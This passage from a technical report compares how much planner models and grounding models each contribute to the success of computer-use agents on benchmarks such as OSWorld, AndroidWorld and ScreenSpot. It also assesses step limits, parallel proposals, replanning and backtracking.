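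The other 44 tasks failed even though a person had located the elements that GPT-4V named. No grounding model could have taken this agent much past 51.1%, so the success rate with oracle grounding is roughly the limit set by the planner. With automatic grounding the agent failed 56 tasks, and perfect grounding would have prevented only about a fifth of those failures.

The ceiling is approximate because a person can often guess what a vague description means, which gave GPT-4V some help that it wouldn't get from a grounding model.

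Zheng and colleagues also found a gap of 20 to 30 percentage points between automatic and oracle grounding in their offline test, well above the 13.3 points on live tasks. Offline, GPT-4V got 62% to 65% of steps right with a person's help, 33% to 42% with the HTML list, and only 14% to 24% when it had to choose among numbered boxes drawn on the screenshot. On a live site the agent can notice a wrong click and try again, so some of these errors don't ruin the task. The live gap widened on longer tasks, as expected if grounding errors compound.

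### Replacing one grounding model with another

Gou and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the planner and tried three grounding models: SeeClick, UGround, and UGround-V1-7B, a later version of UGround. Cheng's team had released SeeClick with the original ScreenSpot. The table shows the percentage correct on offline tests.

| Test, with GPT-4o as planner | SeeClick | UGround | UGround-V1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
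| ScreenSpot, with GPT-4o's element descriptions | 52.3% | 81.4% | 84.0% |
| Mind2Web, choice of element | 32.9% | 46.8% | 49.1% |
| AndroidControl, given only the user's goal | 41.8% | 48.4% | 49.8% |
| AndroidControl, also given an instruction for each step | 52.8% | 62.4% | 66.2% |

Replacing SeeClick with UGround added between 7 and 29 points. The next upgrade added between 1 and 4.

The two AndroidControl rows show how the planner limits these gains. In the second, GPT-4o also received a human-written instruction for each step, such as "set the hours to 6", so it had less to work out. Both upgrades helped more in that version, because better pointing is useful only when the planner has asked for the right element.

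On ScreenSpot, a much larger grounding model also helped little when GPT-4o wrote the descriptions of what to look for. UGround-V1-7B scored 84.0% and a version with 72 billion parameters scored 84.5%, compared with 86.3% and 89.4% when they used the benchmark's own instructions. The original UGround did better with GPT-4o's descriptions (81.4%) than with the benchmark's instructions (73.3%). A planner's descriptions seem to help a weak grounding model find the target but mostly pass the planner's mistakes on to a strong one.

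On AndroidWorld, where the agent has to complete whole tasks, replacing UGround with UGround-V1-7B raised GPT-4o's success rate from 32.8% to 44.0%, or about 13 more of the 116 tasks. That gain is surprisingly large, given how close the two models' scores were on the offline tests.

Compounding could explain part of the gain. If every task needed ten clicks and every miss were fatal, raising accuracy from 81.4% to 84.0% would multiply the success rate by about 1.37, close to the observed 1.34. But the same assumptions would give the original agent a success rate of only 13%, so it must have needed fewer clicks, had easier ones, or recovered from many of its misses, and compounding then explains less of the gain. Some of the 13-task gain may also be luck. ScreenSpot may also be too easy to show how much the newer model improved, since that model scored almost twice as high as the original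 on ScreenSpot-Pro.

A visual grounding model may add little when the agent already has a reliable way to find elements. On Mind2Web-Live, a set of tasks on live websites, Gou's team compared their agent, which used the grounding model UGround, with an earlier one that picked elements from the HTML. With GPT-4 as the planner, the HTML agent succeeded on 21.1% of tasks and the UGround agent on 23.1%. With GPT-4o, the HTML agent succeeded on 22.1% and the UGround agent on 19.2%. The two agents also received different views of the page, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grounding, but it gives no sign that locating elements visually was better than choosing them from the HTML.

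Agashe and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on OSWorld, trying several models as Agent S2's visual expert with a limit of 15 steps. Agent S2 generally completed more tasks when its visual expert pointed more accurately. UI-TARS-7B-DPO and UGround-V1-7B, two small specialised models, did better in this role than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a large general model. The comparison used their 65-task sample, in which each task is worth 1.5 percentage points, so it can't reliably rank models with similar scores.

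### o3 with and without Jedi

Some of the largest gains come from adding a separate grounding model to a planner that had been locating click targets itself. *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (Xie, Deng and colleagues, 2025) introduced Jedi, a family of grounding models trained largely on four million synthetic examples of icons, interface components and layouts. On its own, GPT-4o completed 5.0% of OSWorld tasks. With Jedi-7B, it completed 22.7% within 15 steps and 27.0% within 100. About four points of the paper's headline gain, from 5% to 27%, therefore came from the longer step limit.

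The effect was even larger with OpenAI's o3. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the benchmark's official results, lists o3 alone at 23.0% and o3 with Jedi-7B at 51.0%, both with a limit of 100 steps. At 15 steps, the scores are 9.1% and 42.4%. Extra steps helped o3 more when it worked alone, probably because it had more misses to repair, but not nearly enough to make up for its bad pointing.

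The 28-point difference is the combined effect of Jedi and the framework around it. The leaderboard classes o3 alone as a general model and o3 with Jedi as an agentic framework, so the instructions, action format or handling of history may also have differed. Each score comes from a single run.

The GPT-4o experiment suggests that most of the improvement came from Jedi. Xie, Deng and their co-authors deliberately used a simple framework. GPT-4o read the task, the screen and its past actions and wrote one instruction, which Jedi turned into an action. GPT-4o's success rate still more than quadrupled. However, even a simple framework can help a planner by requiring only one small step at a time.

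The gains were uneven across types of software, as results collected by Feizi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations*, show:

| OSWorld-Verified tasks | o3 alone | o3 with Jedi-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| Office programs | 14.5% | 46.1% |
| Everyday programs, such as browsers and email | 21.4% | 61.9% |
| Professional programs, such as image and code editors | 38.8% | 75.5% |
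| Several programs in one task | 16.5% | 35.3% |

On operating-system tasks, o3 did slightly better without Jedi, but only by about three tasks. An agent can do many of these tasks by typing commands in a terminal, so poor pointing has little effect. Office and everyday programs need far more clicking, and the success rate there roughly tripled with Jedi.

### Is grounding the primary bottleneck?

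In MMBench-GUI, published in July 2025, Wang and colleagues drew the strongest conclusion in favour of grounding, calling visual grounding "the primary performance bottleneck". As evidence, they report that the success rate rose 2.8-fold when they improved the grounding and kept the same planner, but only 1.15-fold when they changed the planner and kept the same grounding.

The success rates in the table cover 719 tasks, each within a single application, with a limit of 50 steps. The pointing accuracy comes from a separate part of the benchmark.

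| Agent | Pointing accuracy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 2.87% | 9.35% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B alone | 64.32% | 23.02% |
| GPT-4o with UGround-V1-7B | 65.68% | 25.07% |
| GPT-4o with UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 64.32% | 26.60% |

(Elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues write that grounding models raised GPT-4o's success rate from 6.13% to 17.50%. Those numbers are really scores on their efficiency measure, which gives more credit for finishing in fewer steps.)

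The 2.8-fold gain comes from adding UI-TARS-1.5-7B to GPT-4o, which missed 97% of its targets on its own. Almost any competent grounding model would have produced a large improvement over that baseline. The comparison shows that an agent needs to be able to locate its targets, but not how much better grounding would help an agent that already locates them fairly well.

Wang and colleagues also describe the gains from better grounding as nearly linear. Their results with GPT-4o as the planner can't establish this, because they cover only two levels of pointing accuracy, about 3% and about 65%, and a straight line can always join two levels. Of the two agents near 65%, the one with UI-TARS-1.5-7B had slightly lower pointing accuracy but a slightly higher success rate.

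The 1.15-fold gain from a better planner comes from comparing UI-TARS-1.5-7B working alone with the same model clicking for GPT-4o. This covers only two planners and assumes that GPT-4o is the stronger one. GPT-4o is the more capable general model, but UI-TARS was specially trained to operate interfaces. The comparison also changes the agent's design along with the planner, because UI-TARS working alone doesn't have to describe its planned actions to another model.

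The results for each platform suggest that GPT-4o was the better planner on some and the worse one on others.

| Platform | Tasks | GPT-4o alone | UI-TARS-1.5-7B alone | GPT-4o with UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 145 | 3.49% | 15.86% | 26.21% |
| macOS | 35 | 2.86% | 11.43% | 8.57% |
| Linux | 268 | 11.64% | 29.82% | 22.85% |
| Android | 116 | 21.55% | 31.58% | 42.24% |
| Web | 155 | 3.23% | 14.19% | 25.81% |

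Using GPT-4o as the planner raised the success rate by 10 to 12 points on Windows, Android and the web, but lowered it by seven points on Linux, which has the most tasks. The drop on macOS is a single task. The overall gain of 3.58 points is therefore an average of large gains and a large loss. Without the Linux tasks, using GPT-4o as the planner raises the success rate from about 19% to 29%. Better grounding still looks more important on these remaining tasks, since it raises the rate from 8% to 29%, but the comparison is again with almost no grounding at all.

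Even with better grounding, GPT-4o failed most of the benchmark's harder tasks, which involve several applications. It completed 3.68% of them alone and 4.31% with UGround-V1-7B, although its pointing accuracy rose from almost nothing to about 66%. With UI-TARS-1.5-7B it completed 8.78%. Few runs succeeded in any of these conditions, so the exact differences are uncertain, but good pointing clearly wasn't enough. Wang and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to poor memory across applications and to missing actions, such as a way to switch browser tabs. In a planner-executor agent, the planner has to keep track of what the previous application showed.

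A test that could settle the question would cross several planners with several competent grounding models.

### Once the agent can point

The fairest test of diminishing returns compares grounding models that are already useful. In the table, pointing accuracy is the score on OSWorld-G. GroundNext-3B is a small model that Feizi's team trained on human-labelled screens.

| Planner and test | Change of grounding model | Pointing accuracy | Success rate |
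|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on OSWorld, 15 steps | Jedi-3B to Jedi-7B | 50.9% to 54.1% | 22.4% to 22.7% |
| GPT-4o on WindowsAgentArena, 15 steps | Jedi-3B to Jedi-7B | 50.9% to 54.1% | 29.1% to 30.2% |
| o3 on OSWorld-Verified | Jedi-7B to GroundNext-3B | 54.1% to 64.2% | 51.0% to 50.6% |

In the last row, GroundNext-3B was about ten points more accurate than Jedi-7B on both OSWorld-G and ScreenSpot-Pro, but o3 completed one or two fewer tasks with it. These are single runs. When Xie, Deng and colleagues repeated their 100-step GPT-4o test four times, the standard deviation was 1.8 points, so this comparison could miss a real gain of two or three points, but not one close to the 28 points that o3 gained with Jedi.

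Feizi and colleagues reasonably present the result as a success for efficiency, since their model matches one more than twice its size. But it also means that a clear improvement in pointing had no visible effect on the agent's success.

Halving the misses probably saves fewer tasks than one might expect, partly because planners can sometimes repair a miss. A good planner can also supply knowledge that a weaker grounding model lacks. Xie, Deng and colleagues found that Jedi-7B did about as well as UI-TARS-72B on OSWorld-G once the instructions plainly described each target's appearance and position. They concluded that small models were already good enough at pure pointing, and that the larger models' remaining advantage might be background knowledge.

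The pointing tests may also measure the wrong improvements. *Covering Human Action Space for Computer Use* (2026) points out that training and tests still poorly cover interactions other than clicking, so a model can gain ten points and be no better at dragging a slider. The paper also warns that spatial information can be lost when the planner passes instructions to the grounding model in words.

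A better grounding model therefore helps most when the current one is very poor, and it helps less once the agent can hit most ordinary targets. On OSWorld, the gains seem to shrink somewhere above the level of Jedi-3B, which scores about 51% on OSWorld-G, but that level won't hold everywhere. The AndroidWorld result suggests that an agent with a fairly good grounding model can still gain a lot from a better one, and software full of tiny icons should leave more room for improvement than everyday programs.

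## How much does a better planner help when the grounding model stays the same?

Once an agent can locate interface elements reasonably well, a better planner usually raises its success rate more than a better grounding model does. In published comparisons, the gain from a better planner ranges from zero to more than 20 percentage points, and the same change of planner can add three times as much in one framework as in another.

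### Telling the planner the right step

Oracle grounding removes grounding errors without changing the plan. Gou and colleagues came close to the opposite experiment in one version of AndroidControl, where they gave GPT-4o a human instruction for each step. GPT-4o still had to describe the target element, and UGround-V1-7B still had to find it. The instructions raised accuracy on the same 500 steps from 49.8% to 66.2%.

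That is 82 more correct steps, about a third of the 251 the agent had got wrong. This figure is only a rough estimate of how many errors came from planning. The instructions describe what the person in the recording did, so they also tell GPT-4o which of several reasonable routes to take. Some of the 82 steps probably already had good plans that the test had marked as wrong. But GPT-4o can also misread an instruction or describe the wrong element, so the remaining 169 errors include some planning errors as well as missed clicks.

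Replacing the planner had much less effect than supplying the instructions. When Gou's team replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o and kept the original UGround, accuracy on AndroidControl rose from 46.2% to 48.4%, and success on AndroidWorld rose from 31.0% to 32.8%, a difference of two tasks. On Mind2Web-Live, success fell from 23.1% to 19.2%, although both planners completed about 51% of the key steps that the benchmark checks. These results give little sign that GPT-4o, the newer model, was a better planner, and the swap can only show how much planning matters if the two models differ in planning ability.

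### GTA1 with two planners and two grounding models

Savarese and colleagues ran all four combinations of two planners and two grounding models, with a limit of 100 steps:

| Planner | Grounding model | OSWorld-Verified | WindowsAgentArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | GTA1-7B | 53.1% | 47.9% |
| o3 | GTA1-32B | 55.4% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5 | GTA1-7B | 61.0% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5 | GTA1-32B | 63.4% | 50.6% |

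On OSWorld-Verified, replacing o3 with GPT-5 as the planner added about 8 points with either grounding model. Switching to the larger grounding model added a little over 2 points with either planner, even though it is 13.5 points more accurate than the smaller one on ScreenSpot-Pro.

On WindowsAgentArena, upgrading the planner made almost no difference, while upgrading the grounding model helped slightly. Replacing o3 with GPT-5 raised the score by 1.3 points (about two tasks) with the smaller grounding model and lowered it by 0.6 points (about one task) with the larger one. The larger grounding model added 3.3 points with o3 and 1.4 with GPT-5, the same average gain as on OSWorld-Verified.

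Each score seems to come from a single run, so luck could account for some of the differences. Yutori's copy of the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard lists a standard deviation of 1.5 points for ten runs of Agent S3 with GPT-5. If GTA1's scores vary as much, the 8-point gain from a better planner is far too large to be luck, but the 2-point gain from better grounding could be. WindowsAgentArena has fewer than half as many tasks as OSWorld-Verified, so its scores should vary more. Chance could have hidden a real planner gain of 4 or 5 points there, but probably not a gain of 8.

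The Windows result is hard to explain. About two thirds of the Windows tasks come from OSWorld, so a better planner should have helped on both benchmarks. GPT-5 also hadn't reached its limit on Windows. In results collected by Han, Tu and colleagues (2026) for *Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search*, Agent S3 completed 56.6% of the Windows tasks with GPT-5 as its planner, six percentage points more than the best GTA1 agent with GPT-5.

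The OSWorld gain may also overstate the difference in planning. With GPT-5, the agent has an extra instruction to fill in spreadsheet cells by command, which avoids many clicks. GTA1 also uses the planner as the judge that chooses between proposals, so GPT-5 replaced o3 in both roles. The judging probably explains little of the gain, since in a test with o3 on the original OSWorld, drafting eight proposals and judging them added only 1.8 points to the success rate at 100 steps.

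These results show how much two particular upgrades helped a developer in 2025. They also don't show that planning matters four times as much as grounding, because nobody has a common scale for comparing the planner's step from o3 to GPT-5 with the grounding model's step from 7 to 32 billion parameters.

### The same swap in different frameworks

The OSWorld-Verified leaderboard includes several agents that were run with different planners in the same framework. The table combines Yutori's copy of the leaderboard with two scores that Savarese and colleagues list, for GTA1-32B with o3 and Agent S2.5 with GPT-5. Agent S2.5 came between Agent S2 and Agent S3, and the Pointer Agent is a commercial product.

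| Framework | Change of planner | Step limit | Success rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jedi-7B | GPT-4o to o3 | 100 | 29.3% to 51.0% | 21.7 |
| UiPath Screen Agent | GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 50 | 53.6% to 64.4% | 10.8 |
| GTA1-32B | o3 to GPT-5 | 100 | 55.4% to 63.4% | 8.0 |
| Agent S3 | GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 62.6% to 66.0% | 3.4 |
| Agent S2.5 | o3 to GPT-5 | 100 | 56.0% to 58.4% | 2.4 |
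| Pointer Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.7 | 100 | 81.5% to 83.6% | 2.1 |

The Jedi pair shows the largest gain. Both agents used Jedi-7B to locate elements, and neither could use code as a shortcut. Changing the planner from GPT-4o to o3 added almost 22 points, compared with the 28 that o3 gained from adding Jedi. An agent with a weak planner and poor grounding can gain a lot from improving either one.

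Two of the planner swaps were each tested in two frameworks, and the gains differed widely. Replacing o3 with GPT-5 raised the score by 8.0 points in GTA1 and 2.4 in Agent S2.5. Replacing GPT-5 with Opus 4.5 raised it by 10.8 points in UiPath's agent and 3.4 in Agent S3. Luck doesn't explain Agent S3's smaller gain, because its scores are averages of ten runs with GPT-5 and five with Opus. Some frameworks may already make up for some of a planner's weaknesses, which would leave less for a better planner to fix, but the frameworks differ in too many ways to be sure that this is the reason.

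The UiPath comparison also may not isolate the planner's effect. UiPath, a company that sells automation software, has published an account of the GPT-5 version. The planner receives the task, its history and up to two recent screenshots, and the grounding model UI-TARS-1.5 returns the click point. About 11% of the click points fell outside every element that UiPath's own detector could find. In those cases, the program crops a square of 512 by 512 pixels around the point and runs the grounding model again. The account doesn't cover the Opus version, which joined the leaderboard three months later. If UiPath improved the grounding in the meantime, some of the 10.8-point difference is due to that improvement rather than the planner.

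### Better at which tasks?

An overall gain can hide losses on some kinds of software. Han and colleagues list Agent S3's results by category:

| OSWorld-Verified tasks | Agent S3 with GPT-5 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 77.5% | 75.0% |
| Office programs | 66.3% | 75.5% |
| Everyday programs | 61.4% | 63.9% |
| Professional programs | 69.8% | 58.4% |
| Several programs in one task | 51.4% | 57.4% |

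Opus did much better in office programs and on tasks that involve several programs, but worse in the professional programs, the image editor GIMP and the code editor VS Code. UiPath's agent also improved most on office and multi-program tasks, although the available category scores compare GPT-5 at 50 steps with Opus at 100.

The gain on tasks that span several programs is easy to understand, because the planner has to remember what it found in one program while it works in the next. The loss in professional programs suggests that knowledge of particular software also matters, and that a planner can be better overall but still worse at some tasks.

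### What extra steps do to the gap

Han's team tested their own framework, VLAA-GUI, with five planners. ByteDance's Seed 1.8 did the grounding in every case. The scores are for OSWorld-Verified.

| Planner | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.2% | 63.1% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7% | 66.8% | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.1% | 71.1% | 71.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58.6% | 71.0% | 74.9% |
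| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.8% | 73.9% | 77.5% |

The best planner was almost 22 points ahead of the worst with a limit of 15 steps, but less than 9 points ahead with 100. Gemini 3 Flash with 100 steps beat Opus 4.6 with 15. Much of the difference at the 15-step limit therefore seems to come from how quickly the planners work and how many steps they need to recover from mistakes.

The ranking also changed, with Sonnet 4.6 second at a limit of 15 steps and fourth at 100. An experiment with only one step limit could have reached a different conclusion about which of these models plans better.

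In the Jedi experiments, extra steps had the opposite effect, widening the gap between o3 and GPT-4o from 15.6 points to 21.7. Going from 15 steps to 100 raised o3's success rate by 8.6 points and GPT-4o's by only 2.5. One possible reason is that GPT-4o was too weak to benefit from more steps, while Gemini 3 Flash was slow but could often complete the task given enough of them. VLAA-GUI also has components that interrupt repeated actions and check whether a task is complete, and these may have helped its weaker planners use the extra steps.

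Han and colleagues also changed the grounding model once, from Seed 1.8 to MAI-UI, which they describe as the stronger of the two. With Opus 4.5 as the planner and a limit of 100 steps, this raised the success rate from 74.9% to 76.3%, or about five tasks. As in GTA1, switching between competent grounding models made less difference than switching between the weakest and strongest planners.

The planners differed most in professional programs, where success with a 100-step limit ranged from 57.1% with Sonnet 4.6 to 83.7% with Opus 4.6. Depth of reasoning, which Han's team suggest matters more on difficult tasks, can't fully explain this gap, because Gemini 3 Flash, the weakest planner overall, reached 67.3% on the same tasks. Sonnet's score on these tasks was the same at all three step limits, so allowing more steps didn't help.

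### What else changes with the planner

Replacing the planner often changes more than the choice of the next step. In VLAA-GUI, the planning model also writes code, reviews the agent's recent actions and judges whether the task is complete, so replacing it affects all of these functions. A model that writes better scripts can raise the success rate even if it would have clicked the same buttons. For Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Han and colleagues also used a newer model to search for instructions online, so those two scores aren't strictly comparable with the rest.

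The new planner may also read the screen better. This report counts screen reading as part of planning, because choosing a step depends on identifying what is on the screen. A higher success rate therefore doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning. A planner that fails to detect that a button is greyed out will make a bad plan even if its reasoning is sound.

Better wording can also improve grounding. In Gou and colleagues' tests on ScreenSpot, the same UGround model found 75.6% of the targets when GPT-4 wrote the element descriptions and 81.4% when GPT-4o wrote them. GPT-4o therefore made the clicks more accurate, even though it brought little or no gain on whole tasks. We can't tell from a success rate alone whether a planner led to more accurate clicks or made better decisions.

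These problems affect the experiments in the previous section less, because a grounding model does only one thing and replacing it rarely changes anything else in the agent. Those experiments therefore isolate the effect of grounding fairly well. A planner swap measures the combined effect of several abilities, which is one reason to expect larger measured effects from it.

### Scaling one role at a time

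In *Planner Matters!*, Wu and colleagues divide their agent into a planner, an actor and a memory manager, which retrieves notes from earlier successful runs. They used larger models for one component at a time, keeping the other two fixed, and then for all three together. The models were the 3-, 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks came from three of the WebVoyager sites: Amazon, Google Maps and the recipe site Allrecipes.

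For each series, they fitted a line of the form:

y = α log(x) + β

Here y is the success rate in per cent, x is the model's size in billions of parameters, and α is the slope, which measures how quickly success rises with size. R² is the share of the variation in success that the line accounts for.

| What the researchers made larger | Slope α | R² | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 16.0 | 0.82 | 12.7 |
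| Actor | 12.0 | 0.76 | 13.0 |
| Memory manager | 5.6 | 0.89 | 12.7 |
| All three | 15.6 | 0.58 | 18.1 |

The logarithm is probably base 10, because with natural logarithms the last line would predict a success rate above 100% for a model with 200 billion parameters. With base 10, a planner ten times as large adds 16 points and an actor ten times as large adds 12.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the planner is the main bottleneck, since enlarging it alone gives about the same slope as enlarging all three components together. But enlarging the actor alone gives 77% of that slope, so by the same reasoning the actor is a bottleneck too. The separate slopes add up to 33.6, more than twice the combined slope, so the gains must overlap. A strong planner can apparently make up for some of a weak actor's mistakes, and vice versa.

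The difference between the planner and the actor is also uncertain. If each line was fitted to four points, one per model, the R² values imply a standard error of about 5 for each slope, so a gap of 4 between the slopes is well within that error. The evidence that both roles matter more than the memory manager is somewhat stronger.

The position of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the largest model on the graph, is partly a guess because Google hasn't published its size. A footnote in the paper puts GPT-4o, another closed model, at 200 billion parameters but gives no figure for Gemini, and neither does the rest of the paper. A different guess would change every slope but probably not the order of the three roles, because Gemini is at the end of each line.

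A more serious problem is that success doesn't seem to rise steadily with model size. When the same model filled all three roles, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen averaged about 14% on the three sites, the 7-billion-parameter version about 48%, and Gemini about 46%. These figures support the claim that a very small model is too weak to run the agent, but not that each further increase in size improves success.

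The scores are also noisy. The 7-billion-parameter agent completes 35.6% of the Allrecipes tasks in one of the paper's tables and 24.4% in another, with what appears to be the same set-up. Each site has only about 40 tasks, the websites kept changing during the research, and the agents were limited to 15 steps. VLAA-GUI's results show how much a low step limit can change the gap between planners.

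The actor chooses elements by number instead of locating them on the screen, so its slope of 12.0 is a poor guide to the value of better pointing. The planner's lead would be larger if choosing elements counted as planning. The actor would matter more if it also had to locate the elements.

### One model in one role or two

Wu's team also tested whether dividing the work between a planner and an actor helps when both run on the same model. They compared this setup with the model working alone, then added the memory manager. The table gives the average success rate on four WebVoyager sites, the three above and the course provider Coursera.

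| Model | Single model | Planner and actor | With memory manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.3% | 40.6% | 44.7% |
| GPT-4o | 20.4% | 44.2% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.0% | 40.7% | 43.6% |

Splitting planning from execution more than tripled Qwen's success rate and more than doubled GPT-4o's, but Gemini gained less than five percentage points. Each model working alone also selected elements by number, so better pointing can't explain the improvement. The split added a written plan, which the agent updated after each action, and a step where it chose one subgoal before acting.

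Separating the planner from the actor can help, as one shopping task on Amazon shows. The single model kept rewording its search until it ran out of steps and never used the filters at the side of the page. When the first results were mixed, the split agent changed its plan and instructed the actor to set a price filter.

Gemini probably gained less because it already reasons at length before it answers, so a separate planning stage added little. The split also adds computation, with two model calls per step instead of one, or three with the memory manager. Wu and colleagues argue that the gains are larger than extra computation alone would produce, but they don't test a single model with the same number of calls.

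These results are hard to reconcile with a simple scaling law. With a planner and an actor, all three models scored within four points of each other, although their single-model scores were almost 24 points apart. Organising the planning better improved the smallest model's score more than replacing that model with Gemini would have.

The paper also describes a failure with more than one cause. The agent was looking for a surge protector on Amazon when the actor clicked through to the wrong page. The planner then kept issuing the same subgoal until the task failed. Upgrading either the actor or the planner might have made this run succeed, and a researcher might then have credited the success to whichever component was upgraded.

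### Plans written before the agent sees the screen

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) make the planner's job much harder by never letting it see the screen, for security reasons. The planner writes a complete program before the episode starts, and a second model then looks at the screenshots, answers the program's queries and returns click points. For example, the program might check whether a cookie banner is visible and contain different instructions for each answer. The average plan has about 213 lines of code and 40 branches, and roughly half of it is fallbacks that never run.

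The researchers kept this arrangement and changed the model that reads the screen. The table shows how many of 60 OSWorld tasks the agent completed.

| Model that reads the screen | First attempt | Within five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 25 (41.7%) | 39 (65.0%) |
| OpenCUA-32B | 22 (36.7%) | 40 (66.7%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23 (38.3%) | 41 (68.3%) |

These models scored 24.4%, 28.7% and 37.7% when they worked alone on the full OSWorld benchmark with up to 15 steps per task. When they served as grounding models for the same planner, swapping one for another made little difference. Foerster and colleagues conclude that performance depends mainly on the planner.

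The choice of tasks weakens that conclusion. Judging by the counts, these 60 are the tasks UI-TARS had already solved by itself. A small model therefore reads the screen well enough for these tasks, which left little room for a model with better screen reading to do better. The three models might have differed more on a random sample.

Changing the planner gave a less clear result. Foerster's team tried nine planners on 17 tasks. GPT-5 completed 12 and Grok-4, the runner-up, completed 10. A difference of two tasks is too small to tell which of those models is better, but the researchers also report that weaker planners failed by leaving out fallbacks for unexpected screens or lacking a reliable strategy for complicated programs.

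The strongest evidence from this work comes from changing how the planner plans. With general instructions, the agent completed 11 of the 60 tasks within three attempts. The researchers then told the planner to observe the screen and check an assumption before acting. They also gave it a function for making those checks and advice on routine problems such as cookie banners. With UI-TARS still reading the screen, the agent completed 35 tasks. Some of that gain comes from the new function and the advice, but none of it required a better model for finding elements.

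Planning matters more in this design than in an ordinary agent because the planner has to anticipate every screen in advance and can't revise the plan after each new screenshot. On 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had apparently solved alone, the agent with a fixed plan and Claude as its screen reader completed 56.9%, even with five attempts. Most of the tasks it failed probably needed a decision that the planner couldn't make without seeing the screen.

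## Can extra computation while the agent runs make up for a weak planner?

Extra computation can partly make up for a weak planner. A planner that picks the wrong step may pick the right one on another try, so the framework can run it several times, check its output, or repeat the whole task and keep the best attempt. These methods require more model calls but no changes to the models. Most gains are between two and ten percentage points, and weak planners gain most when a stronger model evaluates their output.

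### Several proposals for each step

At each step, GTA1 gives its planner the same task, history and screenshot K times in parallel and collects K proposed actions, whereas an agent normally carries out the first action its planner writes. A judge model, which can be the planner itself, compares the proposals with the user's request and the current screen, then picks one. The framework carries out that action and discards the others.

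The judge has to choose without seeing the result of any proposal. A chess program can try sequences of moves on an internal board before it makes a move, but a GUI agent acts on the real system and can't undo many of its actions. Savarese and colleagues therefore consider it impractical to look ahead over whole sequences of actions.

With o3 as both planner and judge, generating eight proposals per step raised success on the original OSWorld from 41.3% to 43.4% with a 50-step limit, and from 43.4% to 45.2% with a 100-step limit. Doubling the step limit helped about as much. Each gain is about seven tasks, so some of it could be luck. The framework makes nine large-model calls per step instead of one, but the eight proposals are generated in parallel and add little delay.

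Savarese and colleagues also tried the method on UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much smaller model. With 32 proposals per step, the model did better in 15 steps than in 100 steps with one proposal. In one task, the user wanted a flight from Dublin to Vienna, but the search form had London Stansted as the departure airport. Without sampling, the agent failed to change the field and then scrolled through the page looking for the flight, whereas with sampling it kept working on the search form until the form was correct.

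Other weak models did worse. In *CANDID*, Lee and Choi (2026) used the open model Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B as the planner in GTA1's framework, with four proposals per step. Its success rate on OSWorld fell from 35.3% to 25.2%. This was a single run, and the model also had to write plans in GTA1's format for a separate grounding model, so sampling may not explain the whole loss. But when Qwen sampled candidates at every step in its original set-up, it scored only 23.5%. It falsely claimed success less often, but it reached the step limit on 239 tasks instead of 135, possibly because a weak judge keeps switching between routes and finishes none of them.

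### Rewriting the plan

Agent S2's manager rewrites its remaining subgoals each time one is completed, using the old list, the user's request and the latest screenshot. A reactive version would change them only after a failure. This proactive replanning helps because the first screen often doesn't show everything the plan depends on, such as the actual name of the screen-dimming setting.

Agashe and colleagues compared the two versions on 65 OSWorld tasks. With proactive replanning, the agent completed three more tasks with a limit of 15 steps (4.62 percentage points) and four more with a limit of 50 (6.15 points). Proactive replanning requires one more manager call for each completed subgoal. The sample is too small to show how large the benefit is.

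Frequent replanning may not need a separate manager. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) ran Agent S2 with GPT-5, then removed the manager so that the worker could change its own plan at any step. Success on OSWorld rose from 48.8% to 57.9%, while the average task went from 74 model calls to 41 and from 39 minutes to 19. They suggest that a strong model can keep track of a short plan without a manager, and that a manager's subgoals can become outdated while the worker is still following them. Extra planning calls can therefore make an agent slower and less successful.

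### Backing out of a wrong turn

A new plan may not help if the agent is already in the wrong state. *BEAP-Agent* describes a framework based on depth-first search. In a GUI, this means following one sequence of actions until it is blocked, then returning to the last screen state with an untried action and trying that action instead.

In the paper's notation, U(s) is the set of actions that the agent hasn't yet tried in state s. If U(s) contains an action, the agent takes one. If it is empty, the agent goes back to the nearest earlier state that still has an untried action. No agent could really try every possible click, so in practice a model decides when a route is blocked:

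1. The planner, GPT-4o, writes a list of subtasks.
2. The actor, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, chooses and carries out the next action.
3. A tracker, also GPT-4o, updates the list and decides whether to continue, backtrack, give up or finish.
4. To backtrack, the actor uses the history to work out how to return to an earlier state, and the tracker checks whether it got there. The planner then writes a new plan that avoids the failed route.

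With a limit of 50 steps, the agent completed 28.2% of OSWorld tasks. It completed 26.3% without backtracking and 23.6% without the progress tracker. Removing the tracker also stops the agent from updating its plan, so tracking progress seems to matter at least as much as backtracking.

The agent tried to backtrack on 35.8% of tasks, or about 132. It returned to a usable state in 65.5% of attempts and needed 2.72 steps on average. Yet the backtracking mechanism raised the success rate by only 1.9 points, or about seven tasks. Returning to a usable state was apparently easier than finding a better plan from there, which still depended on GPT-4o. With the same step limit, GTA1-7B with o3 completed 41.3% of tasks with a single proposal per step and no backtracking. GTA1-7B is a better grounding model than UI-TARS-1.5-7B, but the 13-point difference still suggests that a better planner helps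 far more than backtracking.

### When to stop, change course or look something up

Han and colleagues gave VLAA-GUI three mechanisms for moments when planners often go wrong:

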